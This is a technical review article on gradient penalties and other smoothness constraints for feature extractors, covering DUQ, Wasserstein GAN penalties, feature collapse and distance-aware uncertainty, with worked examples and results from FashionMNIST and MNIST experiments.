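# Gradient penalties and other smoothness regularisers for feature extractors: effects on accuracy, distance-aware uncertainty and training stability

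## Why would an uncertainty estimate need a smooth feature extractor?

A neural classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. This doesn't determine how the classifier treats inputs unlike those examples, and in practice it often places them in one of its classes with high confidence. Smoothness regularisers are additions to training that limit how quickly a network's output, or an intermediate result, changes when the input changes. Researchers first used them to improve accuracy on new data and resistance to small malicious changes to the input. Since about 2020, researchers have also used them to make a single network's uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs.

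Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which is usually nearly the whole network, and an output layer. The feature extractor turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers $h(x)$, called the features, and the output layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, as the simplest score for spotting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, unlike in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source.

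### What softmax confidence measures

Suppose a classifier is trained on points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a plane, with one class clustered tightly around $(-1, 0)$ and the other around $(1, 0)$, and it learns to give the second class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3x_1})$. The decision boundary, where both classes have probability one half, is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. The confidence is 0.95 at the centre of the second cluster, and also at $(1, 1000)$, which is almost a thousand units from the nearest training example. At $(10, 0)$, also well outside the data, it exceeds 0.999999. The confidence is high at these distant points because it depends only on the distance to the boundary, not on the distance to the training examples.

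Deep networks can also be highly confident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance travelled, so for almost every direction the confidence in some class tends to 1. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, but it also needs an unbounded input space. Pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly cover images. The paper also shows that radial basis function (RBF) networks,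 whose outputs depend on distances to stored points, avoid this problem by giving nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a way to score detectors

A prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because it is new. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as high for noisy or ambiguous inputs and not reduced by more data. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike any seen before and falls once that input is added to the training set. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 has high aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph of a shirt has high epistemic uncertainty. Softmax probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty, since training on overlapping classes produces intermediate values. For the shirt, however, Mukhoti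 and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data may give probabilities with low entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), high entropy or anything in between.

These are working definitions. *Position* (2025) points out that some researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the models still compatible with the data, and others with the number of such models. If two flatly opposed models remain, the uncertainty is large under the first definition but close to zero under the second. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary training data removes the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it entirely.

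Experiments mostly avoid the dispute by testing whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have an AUROC of 1 even if its scores can't be interpreted as probabilities.

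A high AUROC also does not establish that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well in every sense. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the best possible OOD score is the density of unfamiliar inputs divided by the density of familiar ones, and that this ratio does not depend on how wrong the classifier is. They scored fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate each method's avoidable error on each input. Ranking the methods by how well they identified that error gave a largely different order from ranking them by OOD detection. The AUROC figures that dominate this literature are therefore stronger evidence about novelty detection than about anything else.

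By this measure, softmax confidence does better than the plane example suggests. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) collected AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for it across image datasets and architectures, and found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that unfamiliar images rarely contain the patterns that the later layers respond to, so the features of these images tend to be small or oddly combined, and confidence drops. When confidence did not drop, overlap between the features of unfamiliar images and those of training images was more to blame than the kind of extrapolation in the plane example. Much of the problem therefore lies in the feature extractor, and changing the output layer cannot fix it.

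### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, stated what a better estimate should do. A classifier is distance-aware if some summary of its predictions, such as their entropy or variance, has the form

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the training domain, $d$ is the average squared distance from $x$ to the training examples, and $v$ is monotonic. The distance has to be a meaningful one for the data. For sentences that would be difference in meaning, and a raw count of changed letters would not do.

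Their argument for wanting this property is a minimax one, that is, it minimises the worst possible outcome. Training data reveal the right probabilities inside the training domain and reveal nothing about the right probabilities outside it. Imagine then that an adversary chooses the true answer everywhere outside, and grade the predictions with a loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). With ten classes, a uniform prediction costs $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ whatever the adversary does. A prediction of 0.99 for one class leaves about 0.001 for each of the others, and the adversary picks one of those, at a cost of 6.8. Any departure from uniform puts some class below one tenth and so raises the worst case. The optimal prediction is therefore

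$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{inside})\,P(\text{inside}) + \tfrac{1}{K}\,P(\text{outside}),$$

with $K$ the number of classes. In words: trust the model inside the training domain and predict uniformly outside it.

The formula is usable only if the classifier can estimate the probability that $x$ lies inside the training domain, and distance is used to estimate it. This step is plausible but looser than the algebra before it, since a density estimate could supply the same probability. The adversary is also a pessimistic assumption. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that a non-uniform prediction is still sensible when the new class resembles an old one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. The definition of distance awareness can also mislead if taken too literally, because in the plane the empty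 point midway between the two clusters has a smaller average squared distance to the examples than the clusters have.

The classic model with the intended behaviour is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which predicts by weighting training examples according to their closeness to the input. Its variance is small near training points and rises towards a fixed maximum away from them. It works poorly when applied directly to pixels, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much the content of two images differs. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed combining a feature extractor with an output layer whose uncertainty reflects distance between feature vectors. The feature extractor must also preserve distance, so that inputs that differ in a meaningful way also differ in their features.

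### Smoothness and sensitivity

The second condition has an exact form. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a function with a single output, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, it equals the greatest length of the function's gradient over the input space, provided the space is convex. (With several outputs the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives, takes the gradient's place.) This is why a penalty on gradients can serve as a limit on stretching. Preserving distance requires a limit on shrinking as well, and the two together make the bi-Lipschitz inequality:

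$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2.$$

The right-hand side is smoothness, which stops a trivial change in the input, such as a little pixel noise, from moving the features far. Without it, an ordinary test image could land far from all training features and look unfamiliar. The left-hand side is sensitivity, which stops two different inputs from receiving the same features.

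A distance-based uncertainty estimate needs a feature extractor that is both smooth and sensitive. As Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) write in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, "a constant function is very smooth, but not very useful." A function that sends every input to the same vector has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies the right-hand side for any $L_2$, but it makes both classification and OOD detection impossible.

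Most networks cannot be fully sensitive to differences between inputs. A typical extractor has fewer features than its input has pixels, and a continuous map into fewer dimensions must give some distinct inputs the same features. Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances approximately, and add that too tight a limit would leave the network unable to learn.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when an extractor maps OOD inputs onto the features of in-distribution ones. The term comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). In the plane example, an extractor that outputs only $x_1$ doesn't reduce classification accuracy, because $x_2$ carries no information about the class. But $(1, 1000)$ then has the feature value 1, at the centre of the second class, so a Gaussian process on that feature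 gives it the same low variance as a familiar point.

A classification loss does not penalise this. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the correct labels, so a feature that does not help predict the label does not lower it. With finite data, such a feature may even do harm by letting the network fit noise. van Amersfoort and colleagues used a nearly identical example to ask whether a huge $x_2$ should be flagged at all. It presumably should be if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but if $x_2$ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels do not show which case applies, and a constraint that forces the features to respond to every change in the input may make accurate classification harder.

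*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) formalises the argument for training sets from a single domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help distinguish one disease from another. The paper proves that a representation that keeps what the labels require and compresses away everything else retains no information about the domain. The theorem assumes complete compression and domain features that are independent of the class features, and real training guarantees neither. The paper's measurements fit a partial loss of domain information better than a total one. With the detection threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, detectors on networks trained on medical images still accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A detector using general-purpose pretrained features without further training accepted only 0.9% of out-of-domain inputs, but it missed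 79.7% of new classes within the domain.

Feature collapse concerns unfamiliar inputs, unlike the related effect of neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss under mild conditions, and cites earlier work which found that features close to neural collapse also make OOD inputs harder to separate.

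A distance-aware output layer does not fix feature collapse and can make it worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies deep kernel learning, which trains an extractor together with a Gaussian process. One term of the training objective improves as feature vectors move onto a common line. In a two-dimensional demonstration with two clusters, an unconstrained extractor squeezed the plane almost to a line and placed a marked point from an empty area on top of one class. A constrained extractor preserved the relative distances.

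The experiments on real images used CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, as the familiar data and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, as the unfamiliar data. One deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which is no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture and were about two percentage points less accurate, so the gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone. The first result still shows that a network can classify 93.6% of familiar images correctly while its uncertainty is useless for detecting unfamiliar ones.

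*CLAPS* (2025) isolated the mechanism more directly, in regression, by holding the extractor fixed and comparing two kinds of shifted input. The last-layer uncertainty widened the prediction intervals, as it should, when the shift appeared in the features. But when the inputs moved far while their features stayed within the familiar range, the errors grew and the uncertainty hardly changed.

### Three families of constraint

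The methods compared below differ in where they apply the limit. Gradient penalties add a term to the training loss that depends on the size of a gradient with respect to the input, at or near the training examples. DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) uses a two-sided penalty, which pushes the size of the gradient up or down towards a target.

Limits on layers constrain the weights, so they apply across the whole input space, including regions without data. The main example is spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights to keep the layer's largest stretching factor below a chosen value. SNGP (Liu and colleagues), DUE (van Amersfoort and colleagues) and DDU (Mukhoti and colleagues) all combine it with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so help keep different inputs apart.

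Constraints on boundaries or margins control the distance between an example and a decision boundary (the margin), but don't limit the overall stretching. A method can measure the margin in the input, the features or the outputs.

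## How does a gradient penalty work, and what does it leave unconstrained?

In its general form, following Rosca and colleagues, a gradient penalty turns the training loss into

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{reg}}}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla_x f_\theta(x) \rVert^2 - t^2\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss for weights $\theta$, $f_\theta$ is the output whose gradient is penalised, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $t$ is the target size of the gradient. The points $x$ come from a distribution $p_{\text{reg}}$, often the training data or a region around them. The penalty discourages any change in the output as $x$ varies when $t = 0$, and pushes the size of the gradient towards $t$ when $t > 0$.

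Ordinary training runs a backward pass through the network at each step to compute how the loss depends on each weight. A gradient penalty needs another backward pass before that one, to compute how the output depends on each input pixel. The second pass then includes how the size of this input gradient depends on the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation".

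### Penalties towards zero and towards one

Drucker and LeCun penalised the gradient of the loss itself, with a target of zero, because they wanted better accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They minimised

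$$H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x H(y, \hat{y}) \rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, between the labels $y$ and the predictions $\hat{y}$. On images of digits and letters, their networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. They remained vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients. A penalty of this kind has no lower limit, so a network that ignores its input altogether incurs no penalty at all.

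The target of one comes from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), which addressed a different problem, training generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is called the critic, and it is trained to maximise its average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones, subject to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Without that limit, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying all its scores. The largest gap the limit allows equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to move the mass of one distribution onto the other.

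Earlier Wasserstein GANs enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a fixed range, which tended to produce overly simple critics. Gulrajani and colleagues instead added the penalty $\lambda(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1)^2$, where $D$ is the critic and $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. They used $\lambda = 10$ throughout.

A one-dimensional example shows why the target is 1. If a generated point is at 0 and a real point is at 3, the critic $D(x) = x$ scores them 3 apart, which is the distance between them. A critic with a slope below 1 would give a smaller gap, and one with a slope above 1 would break the limit. Gulrajani and colleagues prove more generally that if the best critic is differentiable, its gradient has length 1 along the line between each real point and the generated point that the optimal transport plan pairs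 with it.

### DUQ step by step

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, uses the same target in a classifier. Its output layer stores one point per class, the class centroid $e_c$, and classifies an image by its closeness to these centroids. The feature vector $h(x)$ has 512 entries in the version for CIFAR-10. A learned matrix $W_c$ for each class maps this vector to $n$ numbers, and an RBF kernel converts their distance from the centroid into a score between 0 and 1:

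$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The score is 1 at the centroid and about 0.61 when the root-mean-square difference from the centroid equals the length scale $\sigma$. van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\sigma$ by validation accuracy and got 0.1 on both their image datasets. Because each class has a separate matrix, the score for one class need not depend on features that are needed for another.

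DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not sum to one, so an image far from every centroid can score near zero for all classes.

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\, y_c \log K_c + (1 - y_c)\log(1 - K_c) \,\big],$$

with $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. If three classes score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.43$. It approaches zero only as the correct score approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

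Older RBF networks were hard to train, partly because their centroids were unstable. DUQ calculates the centroids as moving averages:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\, n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma) \sum_i W_c h(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ in the current batch, and the sum is over those images. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used for images, a centroid reflects roughly the last thousand batches. Even so, the centroids moved further out with every batch until the researchers also penalised the size of the network's weights.

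Up to this point nothing controls where images from outside the training set land in feature space. The gradient penalty is meant to do that:

$$\lambda \Big( \big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1 \Big)^2.$$

The penalty uses the gradient of the summed scores, which are a single number. This would not work with softmax probabilities, because they always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

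DUQ also differs from Gulrajani and colleagues by keeping batch normalisation in its image networks. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the averages of the current batch. Gulrajani and colleagues removed it from the critic because it makes each output depend on the whole batch, whereas the penalty applies to the gradient for each input separately.

### What the penalty does to one kernel

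The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Take a single class, an input $x$ that is one number, and a feature $h(x)$ that is also one number, with $W_c = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Write $u$ for the distance between the feature and the centroid. The score is $K = e^{-50u^2}$, and its steepness with respect to the input is

$$\left|\frac{dK}{dx}\right| = 100\,u\,e^{-50u^2}\,\lvert h'(x)\rvert.$$

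At the centroid, $u = 0$, so the kernel's slope is zero however steep the feature is, and the penalty is $\lambda(0-1)^2 = \lambda$. For a given feature slope, the kernel's slope is largest at $u = \sigma = 0.1$, where it is about 6.07 times the feature's slope. The kernel's slope can therefore reach 1 only where the feature's slope is at least about 0.165, so the penalty discourages a flat feature.

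With a feature slope of 1, the gradient reaches its target at $u \approx 0.01$, where $K \approx 0.995$ and the classification loss is 0.005. An example can therefore satisfy the penalty while almost at its centroid. The gradient reaches the target again at $u \approx 0.25$, where $K \approx 0.04$ and the classification loss is about 3.2. Between these two points the gradient exceeds the target. At $u = 0.1$ the penalty is about $1{,}280\lambda$, which matters for the training failures discussed later.

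The example also shows that the penalty controls the feature extractor only loosely. If the feature has a slope of 10, the kernel's gradient reaches 1 at $u \approx 0.001$, where $K$ is even closer to 1. A training example near its centroid can therefore have a penalty of zero with a feature slope of 0.2, 1 or 10. The target of 1 applies to the gradient of the kernel scores, so it sets no fixed upper limit on how much the extractor stretches distances.

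### One side or two?

A one-sided penalty applies only to gradients above the target. van Amersfoort and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda \max\Big(0,\; \big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1\Big).$$

Gulrajani and colleagues chose the two-sided form on slight evidence. It did a little better in their early trials, and in a larger comparison it won 100 times to the one-sided form's 77, but the difference was not statistically significant. They expected the two-sided form to do little harm, since the best critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere in the relevant region.

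Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, disputed this. The theorem covers only points that the optimal transport plan pairs up, but training draws real and generated images independently, and between mismatched points the best critic can be less steep. The theorem also assumes a differentiable critic. If the real data lie at 0 and the generated data at $-1$ and 1, the best critic is $1 - |x|$, which has a kink at 0. A smooth approximation has to level off there, and a two-sided penalty penalises the shallow slope. They added that a critic needs no lower limit on its slope, because maximising the gap between the scores already steepens it as far as the upper limit allows.

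The one-sided form did better in their experiments mainly at high penalty weights. On CIFAR-10 they used the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety for which higher is better. The two-sided penalty scored 7.82 and the one-sided 7.86 at $\lambda = 5$, compared with 7.47 and 7.72 at $\lambda = 200$. At $\lambda = 5$, gradients below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty, so the two methods were nearly the same.

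Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective*, also argue for the one-sided penalty, since a gradient of at most 1 is enough to make a critic Lipschitz, but their measurements are less decisive. When they used the gradient's Euclidean length, a Wasserstein GAN had a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 37.6 under the two-sided penalty and 37.8 under the one-sided one, and a GAN with a different loss scored 32.8 and 33.9. The one-sided penalty was clearly better when they measured the gradient by the sum of its absolute components, and results were mixed when they used its largest component. These figures come from a single random seed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe this paper as finding the one-sided penalty better in practice, which overstates its results for Euclidean length, the measure DUQ uses. *Wasserstein GANs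 with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021) notes that the two-sided penalty still seemed to be many practitioners' default.

*$(f,\Gamma)$-Divergences* (2020) proposes that a penalty standing in for a strict constraint should be zero at the exact solution of the constrained problem. The two-sided penalty meets this criterion for the Wasserstein distance, because the solution has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. It generally fails the criterion for the other measures of difference between distributions that the paper studies, which helps explain why the choice of penalty depends on the task.

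It fails for DUQ too, as the kernel example shows. The classification loss is lowest at the centroid, where the gradient is zero and the penalty is $\lambda$. But DUQ's penalty is meant to change the solution. Maximising the Wasserstein objective makes a critic steeper even without a penalty, whereas DUQ's classification loss pulls training examples towards the flat top of the kernel, so the penalty has to keep the gradient away from zero.

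van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two forms on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in a plane, and found the one-sided penalty no better for uncertainty than no penalty at all. This comparison changed more than the lower side, however. Their one-sided formula does not square the excess, so it is also much gentler on steep gradients. The table gives the cost, in multiples of $\lambda$, that each published formula assigns to a gradient of a given length.

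| Gradient length | DUQ, two-sided | DUQ, one-sided | Gulrajani and colleagues, two-sided | Petzka and colleagues, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

For a gradient of length 3, DUQ's two-sided penalty is eight times as large as its one-sided penalty. The two-sided penalty's better result on two moons could therefore come partly from stronger smoothing as well as from its lower limit on gradient length. Squaring the excess in the one-sided penalty would have separated the two explanations.

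DUQ's two-sided formula also has a weakness near zero, which the table doesn't show. Because it squares the gradient length $g$ before subtracting the target, its rate of change is $4g(g^2 - 1)$, which vanishes at $g = 0$. A point where the summed scores are completely flat therefore receives the full penalty of $\lambda$ but no push to become more sensitive. The push is still weak at $g = 0.1$, where the rate is about $-0.4$, compared with $-1.8$ for the formula of Gulrajani and colleagues.

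### Why penalise the summed scores?

Penalising the Jacobian of the feature extractor is the natural way to keep the features sensitive, and van Amersfoort and colleagues agree that it looks preferable at first sight, but it takes much more computation than penalising the gradient of the summed kernel scores. One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number, such as that sum. An exact Jacobian for 512 features therefore takes 512 passes per image, and training must then differentiate through all of them.

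Hutchinson's estimator is a cheaper way to measure the size of the whole Jacobian $J$. It draws a random vector $v$ with one entry per feature, each entry being $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and takes the gradient of the single number $v \cdot h(x)$. That gradient is $J^\top v$, and on average its squared length is exactly right:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J^\top v \rVert^2 = \lVert J \rVert_F^2,$$

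where $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J$. The cost is again one backward pass, but a single draw can be far from the average.

Suppose two features both equal the input $x$. Each has a derivative of 1, so $\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = 2$. The estimate is 4 if the two random signs agree and 0 if they differ, so its average is the correct value of 2. A two-sided penalty squares the deviation from the target, so noise in the estimate raises the average penalty. With a target of 1, the true penalty is $(2-1)^2 = 1$, while the estimated penalty is 9 or 1, with an average of 5. The excess of 4 is the variance of the estimate. Training on the estimated penalty would therefore have the unintended effect of also pushing the network to reduce this variance.

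van Amersfoort and colleagues tried the estimator both on the features and on the vector of kernel scores. Both versions could give good uncertainty on two moons, but the results were inconsistent. Using the same random vector for every image in a batch reduced the noise enough for two moons, yet gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets. They kept the summed scores as the better practical choice, while conceding that this was not the obvious place for the penalty.

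Summing the scores also introduces a distortion, because the slopes of different kernels can cancel. Suppose two centroids are 0.2 apart on one feature, again with $\sigma = 0.1$. At the midpoint, moving towards one centroid raises its score at a rate of 6.07 per unit of feature and lowers the other score at the same rate. The gradient of the sum is therefore zero there, although both scores are changing at their maximum rate.

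### Directions the penalty cannot see

A more basic gap would remain even if cost were no object. Suppose that training could apply the penalty directly to the features, at every point of the input space, and satisfy it perfectly. In the plane, the extractor

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

has the gradient $(1, 0)$, which has length 1 everywhere. Its one-sided and two-sided penalties are both zero at every point. Yet this is the collapsed extractor from the earlier plane example, which ignores $x_2$ entirely. No gradient penalty with a target of 1 distinguishes it from a better one.

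A GAN critic can be right to ignore some directions in the input. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas give an example with real data on the line $x_1 = 1$ and generated data on $x_1 = -1$, where any classifier should learn to ignore the second coordinate. But an uncertainty estimate may need that coordinate, because an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data only there.

Luo and colleagues generalise this to linear maps from more dimensions into fewer. Such a map can have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and preserve distances perfectly in some directions while sending every change in the remaining directions to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The gradient of the summed scores points in only one direction in this space, so a small step in any of the 3,071 perpendicular directions leaves the sum unchanged to a first approximation,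 whatever the length of the gradient.

Penalising the sum of squares of the whole feature Jacobian would not prevent this, because the sum can reach its target even if the features respond strongly in one input direction and not at all in the others. The lower half of the bi-Lipschitz inequality requires a minimum response in every direction, including the one where the features respond least, and a target for the sum does not guarantee that minimum.

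A feature extractor can also lose distances by folding the input space, which maps distant inputs to the same feature. For example, $h(x) = |x|$ has a slope of 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so small steps on either side of zero change the feature by their full length, but $-5$ and 5 still get the same value.

### Points the penalty never visits

The penalty acts only at the points where training computes it, not everywhere, as assumed above. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objected that, in GANs, the sampled points leave large parts of the input space unexamined. DUQ computes its penalty at the training images, so if those show animals and vehicles, the penalty doesn't directly restrict the slope at a photograph of a house number.

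How much freedom this leaves is easy to see in one dimension. Suppose that all the training inputs are whole numbers, and take

$$h(x) = \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}.$$

Suppose the training inputs are whole numbers and the feature is $h(x) = \sin(2\pi x)/(2\pi)$. Its slope, $\cos(2\pi x)$, equals 1 at every whole number, so a penalty that pushes the slope towards 1 is zero at every training point. But $h$ is also zero at every whole number, so all the training inputs share one feature value, as does an input a million units away, and $h$ never exceeds 0.16 in size. A classification loss would stop the classes from merging, but a distant, unfamiliar input could still get the same feature value as one of them. Real networks are unlikely to learn a function this regular, but a correct slope at the training points still doesn't guarantee anything about how far apart their features are, or how far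 they are from the features of other inputs.

Rosca and colleagues see it as an advantage that the penalty acts only locally. Natural images fill a tiny fraction of the space of possible images, and forcing a network to be smooth in the rest of that space can use up capacity that classification needs. For uncertainty estimation, however, a local penalty has a disadvantage, because unfamiliar inputs may come from the regions where it did not act.

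van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unseen directions themselves. They suggest that keeping the gradient above some value prevents the network from becoming locally constant, but they call this argument "speculative" and accept that the features could, mathematically, still collapse. Their case for the two-sided penalty rests on experiments, in which detection of unfamiliar images improved substantially on CIFAR-10 and slightly on a simpler dataset.

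## Does the penalty make uncertainty respond to unfamiliar inputs?

The cleanest test of the penalty is to vary only its weight, λ, in DUQ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this on a toy problem and on two pairs of image datasets. Most later experiments compare DUQ as a whole with other methods, so they are weaker evidence about the penalty itself.

### Two moons

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network, with three layers of 20 units, on 1,000 points from two moons, a toy dataset of two crescents in a plane. Because the inputs are two-dimensional, they could plot the uncertainty everywhere, including far from the data.

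Without a penalty, DUQ assigned high certainty even to points far from both crescents. With the one-sided penalty, regions of high certainty still extended beyond the data. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high on the crescents and low elsewhere, including in the gap between them. The researchers also tested a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starts. Its predictions were uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because the networks had all learned nearly the same diagonal line.

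These results are shown only as pictures, without scores. Gao and Zeng (2021) re-ran the released code with the two-sided penalty for *Machine Learning (CS282) Final Project*, a student report from ShanghaiTech University. Their picture was less clean, with some areas of low uncertainty to the right of the data. They suspected that the penalty was unstable.

Two moons is also a poor guide to performance on images. The ensemble failed on it but slightly outperformed DUQ on CIFAR-10. A reversible feature extractor, which cannot discard information about its input, did well on two moons, but van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get strong accuracy and uncertainty from such extractors on images. Yet they compared the one-sided and two-sided penalties only on two moons. Their image experiments varied only the weight of the two-sided penalty, so any benefit there could come from its upper limit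 on the gradient, its lower limit or both.

### FashionMNIST against MNIST

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then tested whether DUQ was more uncertain about MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in the same format.

For batch normalisation, the researchers used averages from the training set instead of the test batch. Test-batch averages would make a batch containing only digits easy to recognise. That would make the test unrealistically easy, since unfamiliar images rarely arrive in bulk in practice.

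To choose λ fairly, they used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. They did not choose λ by accuracy because they expected the penalty to reduce it, and choosing λ by its results on MNIST would have assumed advance access to the unfamiliar data. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| λ | Accuracy on FashionMNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
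| 0 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.933 ± 0.009 | 0.948 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.946 ± 0.018 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% ± 0.1 | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 0.948 ± 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% ± 0.1 | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 0.946 ± 0.014 | 0.932 ± 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% ± 0.1 | 0.945 ± 0.018 | 0.934 ± 0.006 |

On MNIST, the AUROC rises from 0.948 without the penalty to a peak of 0.955 at λ = 0.05. By λ = 0.5 it has fallen to 0.932, and accuracy has dropped from 92.4% to 92.0%. The evidence that a large weight lowers the AUROC is stronger than the evidence that a small one raises it. With five runs per setting, the gain of 0.007 is a little under twice its standard error, and it is the largest of six attempts. The loss of 0.016 relative to no penalty is more than three times its standard error.

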